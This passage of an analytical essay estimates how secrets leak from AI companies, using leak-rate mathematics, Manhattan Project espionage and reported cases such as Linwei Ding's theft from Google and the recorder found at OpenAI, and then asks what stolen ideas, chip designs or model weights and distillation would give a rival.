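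Outsiders may also discover an idea independently, and cutting staff does not reduce that risk. If they do so at an average rate of *r* times a year, the chance of losing exclusive possession of the idea within *t* years is 1 − exp(−(*Np* + *r*)*t*). Outsiders took about six years to match Ellis and about fifteen to match IBM. If those delays are treated as averages, the chance of rediscovery in any one year is roughly 15 per cent and 6 per cent. Two cases are far too few for a reliable rate, and the chance surely rises as more outsiders work on the problem. But both figures are well above the 1 per cent risk of a leak from a group of 100 at the lower leak rate. Below a certain size, a project is more likely to lose exclusive possession of an idea through a rival's research than through an insider's leak.

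### Grimes's estimate

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to estimate *p*, the rate at which people leak, to show that a large scientific hoax could not stay hidden for long. He used three real scandals that insiders had revealed: PRISM, the NSA's surveillance of internet users, which Snowden exposed; the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from African American men with syphilis; and misleading forensic evidence from the FBI laboratory.

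For each scandal, Grimes estimated how many people could have known and how long the secret lasted. He then assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the story broke, and solved for *p*.

| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated chance that a given person leaks in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 1 in 244,000 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 1 in 238,000 |
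| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 1 in 4,100 |

He used the lowest rate for most of his calculations, to favour the conspirators. Even so, a faked moon landing involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have had a 95 per cent chance of exposure within 3.7 years. To keep the risk under 5 per cent for ten years, a conspiracy could have no more than 1,257 members.

Grimes set the yearly rate of leaks at 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, the chance that at least one of the *N* people leaks in a year, instead of the usual *Np*. The two are almost equal for small groups, but his rate can never exceed one leak a year, however many people know. For the moon landing, *Np* is about 1.7 and his rate is about 0.8. With *Np*, the hoax would reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure in 1.8 years. His formula therefore makes very large conspiracies look safer than *Np* does.

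The paper also contained a mathematical mistake, which readers spotted within three days. For groups whose members gradually die, Grimes drew curves in which the chance that the secret had come out rose for some years and then fell. That chance cannot fall, because a secret stays revealed once it is out. A commenter on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, compared this to a medical study in which "dead patients spring back into life". Grimes had calculated each point as if the number of people alive at that time had been the same from the start.

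About five weeks after the paper appeared, Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the equation with one that adds up the risk as the group's size changes. This did not affect the results for groups of constant size, on which he had based his conclusions. He used the corrected equation again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

The correction matters for companies because people who leave still know what they learned. If a project has 1,000 staff and replaces 200 of them every year, 2,000 people will have learned its secrets after five years, though those who left may know only the older ones. At a leak rate of 1 in 10,000 per person per year, the chance of a leak over those five years is 53 per cent. Counting only current staff would give 39 per cent.

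Critics thought the data were a bigger problem than the calculus. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objected to drawing a general rate from three cases with guessed headcounts. Grimes had counted the NSA's entire workforce, but Robbins thought the number who knew about PRISM might be in the hundreds or even the tens. If it was 300, the same method gives a rate 100 times higher, about 1 in 2,400. Chris Bauch, the handling editor of Grimes's paper, replied in the discussion on the journal's website that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had been open about their weaknesses.

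Hagen raises the same objection. He suggests that even a real moon-landing hoax might have needed only a few hundred people who could give it away, about a thousandth of the number Grimes assumed. He also thinks the Tuskegee study is a strange example, because its doctors deceived the patients but published their results in medical journals, where any doctor could have read about what they were doing.

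Two errors bias Grimes's estimate in opposite directions. Counting too many people makes *p* too low, while choosing only scandals that came to light makes it too high. Grimes admitted the second problem but thought his high headcounts more than made up for it. He may be right about PRISM, but nobody can check the claim in general without the cases that never came out. The highest of his three rates is sixty times the lowest. For 3,000 people over one year, the lowest rate gives a 1 per cent risk of exposure and the highest gives 52 per cent.

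A more basic problem for an AGI project is that Grimes measured public exposure. Snowden and the other two whistleblowers wanted the public to know, but a spy wants to inform only one foreign government, so a theft can succeed completely while the secret still looks safe by Grimes's measure. The Manhattan Project would count as a success until August 1945, when the government itself announced the bomb.

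A spy's audience is also easier to convince than the public. Hagen points out that confessions and rumours often fail to persuade the public because outsiders cannot tell which are true. An intelligence service can act on a report that no newspaper would print, and it may have a second source to check the report against, as Moscow did with Fuchs and Hall.

### Testing the formula on Los Alamos

Los Alamos shows that a rate for public exposure can be badly wrong for espionage. Ord cites an Atomic Heritage Foundation estimate that 6,000 to 10,000 scientists worked on the American bomb, roughly a third to a half of them at Los Alamos. Historians have identified four spies among, or working alongside, those 2,000 to 5,000 Los Alamos scientists.

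Suppose each of 3,000 people had the same chance of becoming a spy over two years, independent of the others. At Grimes's lowest rate, the chance of four or more spies would be about one in 70 million. At 1 in 10,000 a year it would be 0.3 per cent, and at 1 in 1,000 a year it would be 85 per cent. Los Alamos is famous partly because it had so many spies, so it would be a mistake to treat it as typical. The headcount is also rough, since it covers scientists, while Greenglass was a machinist and Seborer a technician. But these problems are far too small to make the lowest rate plausible. Either Soviet spies were much more common than whistleblowers, or their decisions to spy were connected.

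Both were probably true. All four men had communist beliefs or connections. Greenglass became a spy through his brother-in-law, and Walker similarly later recruited a friend and his own son.

When leaks come in clusters, the formula overstates the chance of having any leak. If 3,000 people produce an average of 0.3 leakers a year and the leakers act separately, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 26 per cent. If leakers always come in threes, there are only 0.1 groups a year on average, and the chance falls to 9.5 per cent. But each leak then exposes what three people know, and the recipient can check their accounts against each other.

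Something that affects the whole staff, such as a war or a scandal about the leadership, can also raise everybody's *p* at once. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000, and the project cannot tell which. For 3,000 people over one year, the risk is the average of 26 and 95 per cent, or about 60 per cent. Putting the average *p* into the formula would overstate the risk, at 81 per cent. But the managers are much less sure of their position than a single figure suggests, because they cannot tell whether their risk is 26 or 95 per cent.

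The risk also depends on who is after the secrets. No one at Los Alamos is known to have spied for Germany, though some of the staff spied for the Soviet Union under the same rules. A low leak rate may only mean that nobody capable has tried to recruit the staff. A company that has dealt only with journalists and competitors therefore has little evidence of how its staff would respond to a foreign intelligence service.

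Finishing a project sooner reduces the risk that loyal employees will turn against their employer, but not the risk of hiring someone who is already a spy. The formula's yearly rate implies that halving a project's length halves its risk, which is reasonable for the first risk but not the second. Fuchs was already a Soviet agent when he arrived at Los Alamos, so a faster project would still have had a spy in it from his first day. If 1 in 1,000 recruits is disloyal when hired, a project that hires 3,000 people has a 95 per cent chance of hiring at least one such person, however long it lasts.

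The least realistic assumption is that everyone is equally likely to leak. Recruiters look for people with access. Soviet intelligence, for example, tried to recruit Oppenheimer. People also differ in how discreet they are. Hagen cites Fletcher Prouty, a liaison between the US military and the CIA in the early 1960s, who regarded some of the people he worked with as professional secret-keepers. Such people may be much more reliable than the average employee, but their access also makes them more attractive to recruiters.

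Being small can do much less to protect a project if some of its staff are much more likely to leak than others. A project might have 3,000 staff, 50 of whom understand its most important ideas. If foreign intelligence services concentrate on those 50, each might have a 1 in 100 chance of leaking in a year, and each of the others a 1 in 10,000 chance. The 50 would then produce an average of 0.5 leaks a year and the other 2,950 about 0.3, so the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 55 per cent. If the project shrank to 100 people but kept the same 50 experts, the risk would fall only to 40 per cent. It would be 1 per cent if all 100 had the lower rate.

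These numbers are invented, but they show why headcount is a poor guide to risk. Dismissing people who know nothing important barely lowers the risk, while sharing the main ideas with more colleagues raises it by giving spies more people worth recruiting. Small trusted groups help if fewer people understand the whole project and the project can protect each of them better. Oppenheimer's weekly colloquium raised the risk because a Soviet recruiter could learn how the bomb worked from people other than Oppenheimer.

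## What has been stolen or leaked from AI companies?

Most known thefts and leaks from AI companies involved people who already had access to the material, as in the atomic and defence cases. A Google engineer copied designs for the company's AI supercomputers, employees have allegedly carried secrets to competitors, and the weights of two models leaked after their makers shared them with outsiders. Almost no thefts of weights from inside a company are publicly known. Reuters reported on 1 October 2026, in an article about letters from the American congressman Ro Khanna, that few thefts of model weights are known.

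### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, came to the United States in 2010 to study and joined Google in May 2019. He worked on software for the data centres where Google trains and runs its AI models. NDTV Profit reports that, according to the first indictment, he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023.

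Google had software to catch this kind of copying. Engadget's *A former Google engineer was arrested for allegedly stealing AI secrets* describes how Ding got past it by copying the contents of Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those. The method took no special skill. Presumably the software was better at recognising Google's own files than new documents with the same contents.

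Prosecutors put the number of files Ding took at more than 500 in 2024 and more than 1,000 in 2025, and at trial they counted more than 2,000 pages. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he took detailed information on Google's Tensor Processing Units, the AI chips it designs for itself, and on its systems built from graphics processors, the more common kind of AI chip. He also took information on a custom network card and on the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. The jury's findings concerned this hardware and software, not model weights.

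Around June 2022, within weeks of the first upload, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up. SFist's *Bay Area Man Arrested For Stealing AI Trade Secrets From Google* (2024), citing the *New York Times*, says a Chinese firm secretly paid him $14,800 a month, plus bonuses and stock options. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. A company document he circulated that November included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", referring to Google's system. Prosecutors say he did not tell Google about either company.

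ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reports that Google learned of further uploads by Ding in December 2023 and sent an internal investigator to question him. Ding said the files were evidence of his work and that he had no plans to leave. Soon afterwards he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned by email.

Google then discovered that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese company. According to CBS News' *Former Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for Chinese firms*, this led the company to his earlier uploads. Prosecutors also said that while Ding was in China, an intern scanned his badge at the office to make it look as though he was at work. The FBI searched his home in January 2024 and arrested him in March.

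Google's monitoring did not raise an alert until about 19 months after the first upload, and the company understood what it had lost only after Ding pitched it to investors at a conference. Someone who had secretly given the same PDFs to a foreign intelligence service would have had no reason to do that.

A jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions on 20 August. Economic espionage requires proof that the defendant knew or intended that his actions would benefit a foreign government, and the judge found too little evidence that Ding did. The Justice Department's announcement of the jury's verdict is therefore out of date where it quotes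 an FBI official saying that Ding stole the secrets "on behalf of China's government".

The dates of the evidence against Ding seem to have mattered. According to the judge's order, quoted in Mint, the question was what he knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023, when he was uploading the files. Some of the prosecutors' clearest evidence of a connection with the Chinese state dates from late 2023, when he already had the files. He applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that he planned to help China reach international standards in computing power. An engineer can steal for his own company and only later seek a government's support for it.

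The seven theft convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Mint and NDTV Profit, both relying on the broadcaster KQED, report that he was also fined $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. The judge refused and called the thefts a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property".

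Ding has appealed his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The Justice Department has appealed to have the espionage convictions reinstated, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up incubator MiraclePlus, and three entities linked to it. The sanctions rest on a 2023 law against the theft of American trade secrets and bar Americans from investing in the five, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

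The State Department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money for a stake. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan and said the sanctions came without warning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets. The sanctions probably hurt MiraclePlus most, because Ding's lawyers had already told the court Zhisuan was defunct.

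### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of the television. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly planting $14 recording device* identifies it as a thumb-sized circuit board that anyone can buy from its manufacturer's website. OpenAI nonetheless called the device sophisticated because it encrypted its recordings and had features for avoiding detection.

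OpenAI used its own AI models to study the recorder and trace it to an employee, then called in the FBI. On 9 October, agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) summarises the criminal complaint. The room had no security camera when the device was placed there, but cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded Alfozan near it nearly a dozen times in September. On 5 October, a camera filmed him inside the room, looking behind the television. The same day, staff found an unattended bag containing his wallet, his identification and a second recorder.

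Investigators also say Alfozan used an AI assistant at work to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and where the executives were. They found that someone had used a chatbot account in his wife's name to ask how to build, hide and remotely operate a recorder.

Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That list does not include conversations, and a recorder in the meeting room could have picked up algorithmic secrets, because meetings there covered technical research, product plans and strategy.

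Officials presented the case as a matter of national security, but the published charges did not accuse any foreign government of directing Alfozan (Constantin, 2026, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*). Prosecutors did raise the possibility. They said in a filing that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him to an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia (Hindustan Times, *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch with a member of Saudi royal*). They also said that a Saudi military official paid for the flight on which Alfozan's wife and infant son left the country after his arrest.

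Alfozan had a one-way ticket for 12 October, which his lawyer described as "prepaid" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*). He also had an interview for American citizenship in November, which his lawyer cited as evidence that he meant to stay (AFP, 2026, *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case*). The prosecutors wrote that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. The judge ordered him held without bail.

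The government's case looked narrower by late November, when prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan was a spy, a trade-secret thief or an agent of another government. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* quotes the judge as saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now". At the same hearing, a prosecutor said that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer.

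The two statements from prosecutors can both be true, though they are hard to reconcile. An engineer normally handles some of his employer's secrets, so finding them on his computer does not prove he stole them. Much depends on how they got there and whether he was allowed to keep them. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

OpenAI found the recorder about two days after someone installed it, far faster than Google found Ding's uploads. But dozens of meetings is a lot for one room in two days, so some recordings may be older or come from other rooms.

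Saudi officials have used insiders at an American technology company before. In 2022 a jury convicted a former Twitter employee, Ahmad Abouammo, of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to unmask their critics. Prosecutors accused a second former employee, Ali Alzabarah, who left the country before they charged him. These cases explain why investigators looked for a Saudi connection, but they are not evidence against Alfozan. In the W-88 case, investigators settled on Wen Ho Lee too early and never found the source.

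### Staff who change employers

Secrets also spread when employees change jobs, and courts then have to distinguish stolen information from what employees know through experience. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, accusing him of copying confidential material about its Grok models before he left. The following month xAI also sued OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI was hiring xAI's staff to obtain its secrets. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the suit against OpenAI because xAI had described its former employees' actions but no misconduct by OpenAI itself. The judge allowed xAI to file an amended complaint.

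The ruling shows that a company can lose a secret without the competitor who gains it being legally responsible. If an engineer brings a training method to a competitor in his head, the first company no longer has it to itself, whether or not the competitor asked for it. But to hold the competitor responsible, a court needs evidence about who asked for what.

Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, claiming that former Apple employees, including OpenAI's chief hardware officer, had brought secret product information with them. OpenAI denies this and countersued in November. According to WAM's *OpenAI accuses Apple of stealing trade secrets, obstructing suppliers* (2026), OpenAI alleges that an engineer who came from Apple and returned there after six months sent dozens of documents about prototypes to his personal phone numbers, then presented OpenAI's projects to Apple executives.

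Apple calls the countersuit a distraction and says the court has already ordered OpenAI to stop using Apple's confidential information, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Countersuit Accuses Apple of Stealing Trade Secrets* (2026). The dispute concerns devices, not AI training, so it has limited direct relevance here. But employees can take a training method on a phone or through a personal account as easily as they can take a drawing of a prototype.

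Criminal charges are rarer than lawsuits, but others besides Ding have faced them. In February 2026 a grand jury in California charged three people in another case involving Google (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Indictment*, 2026). The 14 counts cover conspiracy, theft and attempted theft of trade secrets, and obstruction.

Other disputes concern what employees may tell the public. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 and said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026). The researchers dispute this, and The AZB's *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* reports that they also raised concerns about whether employees could still discuss AI safety. An AI company can use the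 same rules against a spy and against someone who wants to warn the public, so the number of people it fired for leaking would be a poor measure of how many secrets it had lost to rivals.

### Weights, source code and an internal forum

The known leaks of model weights were very different from the theft of a closely guarded file. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama models to approved researchers. About a week later somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them. Meta had given copies to many people outside the company, so keeping the weights private depended on every one of them following the rules.

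A model from Mistral, a French AI company, also leaked. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded it to Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that it was a compressed version of an older Mistral model and that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked it. Neither leak is good evidence of how well a company can guard weights that never leave its own servers.

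Companies have also leaked secrets by accident. In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the source code of its programming tool Claude Code by mistake in a routine software release. The code showed competitors how Anthropic had built a successful product around its models, but it did not include the models' weights.

The following month Bloomberg reported that a small group of people had been using Claude Mythos Preview without permission. Anthropic had released the model only to selected organisations, and said it was investigating possible access through a contractor's systems. Using a model does not give someone its weights, and the company can cut off unauthorised access once it notices. However, a rival can copy some of a model's abilities from its answers.

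The clearest known case of an outsider stealing ideas happened at OpenAI in early 2023. The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into an internal forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The hacker took details from those discussions but did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models.

OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board about the hack in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer data, and they believed he was a private individual with no connection to a foreign government. They may have been right, but a company's own judgement about who attacked it is a weak basis for not telling the FBI, whose job is to find out. Nobody outside the company could check that judgement for more than a year.

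### Why are so few thefts of weights known?

Good security could explain the small number, since weights are easier to guard and monitor than ideas. Ding worked for years on the systems that train Google's models, and prosecutors did not accuse him of taking any weights. But this is weak evidence that Google's defences worked, because he wanted a supercomputer business, and the documents were more useful for that than a finished model would have been.

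Companies may also have failed to notice thefts. Google, one of the richest technology companies in the world, missed a simple method of copying for well over a year. Ding's PDFs were much smaller than a set of weights and so easier to hide, but a foreign intelligence service would have more skill and patience than Ding. It could also run a stolen model on its own computers without showing it to anyone, so the owner would have no outside clue like the one Google got from Beijing.

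The third possibility is that companies know of thefts and have kept quiet, as OpenAI did about the breach of its forum. A company that admits a theft risks its reputation and may invite lawsuits or regulation. Investigators sometimes want to keep a case quiet too, as the government did with the Soviet agents it found in Chicago and Berkeley.

To see how much these last two possibilities matter, suppose that thieves have taken the weights of ten closed models, and that each theft independently had a 1 in 10 chance of becoming public. The chance that the public would have heard of none of them is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. If each theft had an even chance of becoming public, it would be about 0.1 per cent. The absence of known thefts would therefore be quite strong evidence of security only if companies usually noticed and reported them. These numbers are invented because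 nobody knows the true chance of a theft becoming public, but Google's delay and OpenAI's silence both suggest that it is well below one half.

The record of known leaks also overrepresents those by people who want an audience. The Llama and Mistral leaks are well known because the leakers posted the weights publicly. Someone who copied weights for a single customer would leave no such public trace.

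Few people may also have tried to steal a closed model. A company that wants a capable model can download an openly released one for free. It would take on the legal and technical risks of theft only if the closed models were much better and it had enough computers to run them. If few have tried, the record so far is weak evidence of what will happen as closed models become more valuable relative to open ones. Similarly, the Manhattan Project's success in keeping secrets from Germany and Japan was weak evidence of how good its defences were.

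### Penalties and motives

The best-known atomic spies acted mainly from belief, but Ding seems to have wanted money and a company of his own. He appealed to China's national goals in presentations to investors and in an application for government support, but an ambitious founder would be expected to do that whatever he believed. He resembles John Walker more than Klaus Fuchs, except that Walker sold his secrets directly to a foreign government.

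Paying employees in stock that they own only after working at the company long enough gives them a reason to stay, including anyone who has already decided to help someone else. According to prosecutors, the Saudi royal told Alfozan in May 2026 that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. Alfozan, whose base salary was $385,000, agreed but said he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested.

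The punishments have varied widely. Fuchs was sentenced to fourteen years, the Rosenbergs were executed, and Joshua Schulte, who leaked the CIA's hacking tools, was sentenced to forty years. Ding was sentenced to less than a year, which was not unusually light for this kind of crime. Engadget mentions a former Apple engineer who got six months in 2024 for stealing secrets from the company's abandoned car project. NDTV Profit reports that the standard range in Ding's case was zero to six months, and that the judge went above it because he thought it was too low.

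Much of the gap in sentences comes from the law. Fuchs and Schulte betrayed government secrets, while Ding stole a company's property, which courts treat chiefly as a commercial crime unless prosecutors can prove the thief intended to help a foreign state. Even so, each theft count carried a maximum of ten years, so the judge could have imposed a much longer sentence.

Ding's sentence looks like a weak deterrent compared with what he stood to gain. If he collected the reported $14,800 a month for a year and a half, he earned about $266,000, which is more than the restitution and the higher figure for the fine combined. That excludes what Zhisuan might have been worth had it succeeded. His lawyers argued that he had lost far more than money, since he would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company and might have to leave the United States. Those losses matter to someone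 who wants an American career, but they would not deter someone who was planning to go home anyway.

Some atomic spies escaped punishment. Theodore Hall was never charged because the government would have had to reveal its codebreaking, and Oscar Seborer moved to Moscow. Similar problems arise with AI. A company that takes a thief to court has to identify the secrets he stole and defend their value. Ding's lawyers, for example, argued that Google's documents were not trade secrets. A thief who reaches a country with no extradition treaty is out of prosecutors' reach. Judge Tse said of Alfozan in October, "Once he leaves, there's no getting him back".

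## What would a rival gain from stolen AI secrets?

A stolen secret is worth the time it saves the thief. How much time it saves depends on what else is holding the thief back and how soon they would have learned the secret anyway, as it did with the Soviet bomb. The main things a thief could take from an AI company are its ideas, the designs of its computers, and its model weights, and each would speed up a rival by a different amount.

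### Ideas when chips are scarce

The value of stolen ideas depends partly on whether the scaling hypothesis is true. This hypothesis holds that existing techniques will produce AI powerful enough to transform society if developers make their models large enough. If so, developers lack only the hardware and the will to pay for it. A stolen algorithm would then do little for a rival short of chips, and AI would have no equivalent of the atomic bomb's implosion design to steal. If progress depends instead on a few key insights, espionage could matter enormously, because such insights are easy to pass on.

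Spies could still help a rival even if the scaling hypothesis is true. Building a very large model involves choosing and cleaning the training data, keeping thousands of chips working together and fixing many small problems. Even firm believers in scaling admit that this takes a lot of tweaking. The 10,000 pages that Soviet spies took from the Manhattan Project were enough to hold comparable engineering details as well as the main ideas.

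Some of the best recent evidence comes from remarks, leaked in July 2026, that Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, made to investors. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, Liang said he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a model that could compete with the best in the world, but Huawei could give him only 16,000. Huawei's expected output for the year was 750,000, to be divided among all of China's AI companies, so DeepSeek wanted more than a quarter of it. Liang expected the shortage to last at least three years and called it "currently basically unsolvable".

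The remarks DeepSeek's founder made to investors are fairly good evidence that chips, more than ideas, were holding the company back in 2026. He had a motive to blame a supplier rather than his own researchers, but he also had a motive to sound confident, and telling investors that he could not get a twelfth of the chips he needed would not help him raise money.

Stolen ideas would still help DeepSeek, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips a company needs. The RAND researchers estimated that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Suppose a training run takes three months on 200,000 chips. On 16,000 chips it would take 12.5 times as long, or just over three years. If DeepSeek stole methods a year ahead of its own, the computing power it needed would fall by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, and the run would take about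 13 months.

In practice, nobody would start a three-year training run, and DeepSeek would train a weaker model instead. But in this example, stolen methods would shorten the run even though chips are the bottleneck, because better methods reduce the computing power needed. These savings can be far greater than those a bomb designer could get by compressing plutonium harder. To make up for the whole chip shortage, DeepSeek would need methods about 29 months ahead of its own.

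The calculation probably overstates what a thief would gain. The eight-month trend covers 2012 to 2023, when AI companies published much more of their work than they do now, and it averages the effects of many ideas. One stolen idea might save 5 per cent of the computing power, or none. Some methods also help only in very large training runs, which a company with 16,000 chips cannot do. A thief short of chips would have to look for the ideas that reduce the number needed, which takes more understanding than copying everything in a folder.

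### Designs for computers

A rival would take longer to benefit from stolen designs for AI chips and data centres. Liang was complaining about how many chips Huawei could make. Drawings of a better chip, like those Linwei Ding took from Google, would not let Huawei's factories produce more chips, and the factories might lack the equipment to make the stolen design. Pakistan could order centrifuge parts from Urenco's own suppliers, but American export controls are meant to stop Chinese companies from doing the same with advanced chips.

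Officials have accused Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, of getting around export controls on chips. In the summer of 2026 it released Kimi K3, which was close enough to the best American models to alarm Washington. Transformer reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, claims Moonshot trained K3 on advanced Nvidia chips that had been smuggled into China or that it used remotely in Thailand. If he is right, Moonshot had found a way to use the chips themselves, which would have helped it more than having their designs.

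Stolen software can help sooner than stolen hardware designs. When thousands of chips work on one model, each spends part of its time waiting for data from the others. To take invented figures, if a rival's chips were doing useful work 30 per cent of the time and stolen software raised that to 45 per cent, 16,000 chips would do the work of 24,000. That would be a very good result for a thief, but DeepSeek would still have only 12 per cent of what Liang said he needed.

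### A finished system

Stolen weights are much more valuable to a rival without chips, because training them took a huge number of chips running for months. If progress comes mainly from scale, the claim that spying matters less is true only for stolen ideas, because stolen weights become more valuable.

A thief still needs chips to run a stolen model. A single copy needs relatively few, but serving millions of users or running thousands of copies to do research takes a great many. According to Transformer, OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" on about eight times as much effective compute as DeepSeek had in total. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. If DeepSeek obtained that system and devoted all its chips to it, it could run the system at roughly an eighth of the scale OpenAI planned.

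How much a shortage of chips limits a thief depends on what they want the model for. They may need to run only a few copies to break into one company's network, but far more to automate AI research or take the owner's customers. A thief with few chips could therefore do serious damage with stolen weights long before becoming a serious competitor.

Stolen weights also go out of date. They don't include the training data, the training code or records of failed experiments, so they are a poor guide to building the next model. As the owner keeps improving its model, the thief has to break in again or learn to make the improvements itself. In this respect, a copied model is more like John Walker's key lists, which soon needed replacing, than a bomb design.

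### What the rival would have learned anyway

A rival can also get an AI company's ideas without stealing them. The company may publish them, its staff may change jobs, or the rival's own researchers may think of them. A theft saves the rival only the time it would have waited for the first of these to happen.

Several slow leaks can add up to a fast one. Suppose that a rival would learn a certain idea through publication after 24 months on average, through someone changing jobs after 18 months and through its own research after 12. If the three are independent, and each is as likely to happen in one month as in the next, the monthly rates add up:

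1/24 + 1/18 + 1/12 = 13/72

The average wait for the first of them is 72/13, or about 5.5 months, so a thief who takes the idea on the first day gains that much on average, even though the quickest of the three routes would have taken a year on its own. If the owner also has a spy on its staff who would pass the idea on after 12 months on average, the wait falls to 3.8 months, which shortens the owner's lead by less than two months. The numbers are invented, but they show why catching every spy may do little to protect the lead of a company whose staff can leave for a competitor.

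Releasing a product shows rivals that it can be built, even if the company explains nothing, as Hiroshima did for the bomb. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers, and hid most of the steps from users. Four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, and published an account of its training. DeepSeek's work may not have been independent, though, because American officials now say that it was copying from American models at the time.

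Rediscovery is probably much faster in AI than it was in cryptography. GCHQ had the idea of public-key cryptography to itself for about six years, when very few people outside the intelligence agencies worked on the subject. Today many companies and universities are looking for ways to make AI training cheaper, and they start from much the same published work.

People who change jobs can take tacit knowledge with them, which a thief cannot copy. This is skill and judgement that people have but cannot easily write down. In AI research it includes "taste", the sense of which problems and methods are worth trying. Doctoral students pick this up partly by watching how a supervisor reacts when they suggest a topic. If the leading company is ahead mainly because its researchers have better taste, stolen documents will do little to help the others catch up. Nobody knows how large the gap in taste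 is between the best researchers at the leading company and those at the second-best.

A spy could bring tacit knowledge by defecting, but the new employer would have to trust them. George Koval and Oscar Seborer ended up in the Soviet Union, where distrust limited how useful they were. An engineer who accepts a better offer doesn't have this problem, so a rival may learn more by hiring someone than by stealing their files.

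### How distillation works

AI companies also face distillation, a kind of copying that the Manhattan Project did not. It means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, to copy its abilities. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but a competitor can do it with any model it can send questions to.

The competitor writes a large number of prompts, sends them to the teacher and collects the answers. It then trains the student to produce the same text. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) by giving every possible next token a probability. For each token *x* that the teacher wrote, the student's error is

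−log *q*(*x*)

where *q*(*x*) is the probability that the student gave to that token. With natural logarithms, the error is about 0.1 if the student gave the token a 90 per cent chance and 4.6 if it gave it a 1 per cent chance. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring down the average error over all the answers, so the student becomes more and more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

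Someone who had stolen the teacher's weights could do this more efficiently. They could see the probability *p*(*x*) that the teacher gave to every possible token, including the ones it did not choose, and train the student to reduce

−Σ *p*(*x*) log *q*(*x*)

An ordinary customer might see only that the teacher model wrote "probably", while the thief would also see that "possibly" was almost as likely and "certainly" was very unlikely. The student model therefore learns more from each answer, and the owner cannot cut off the thief's access.

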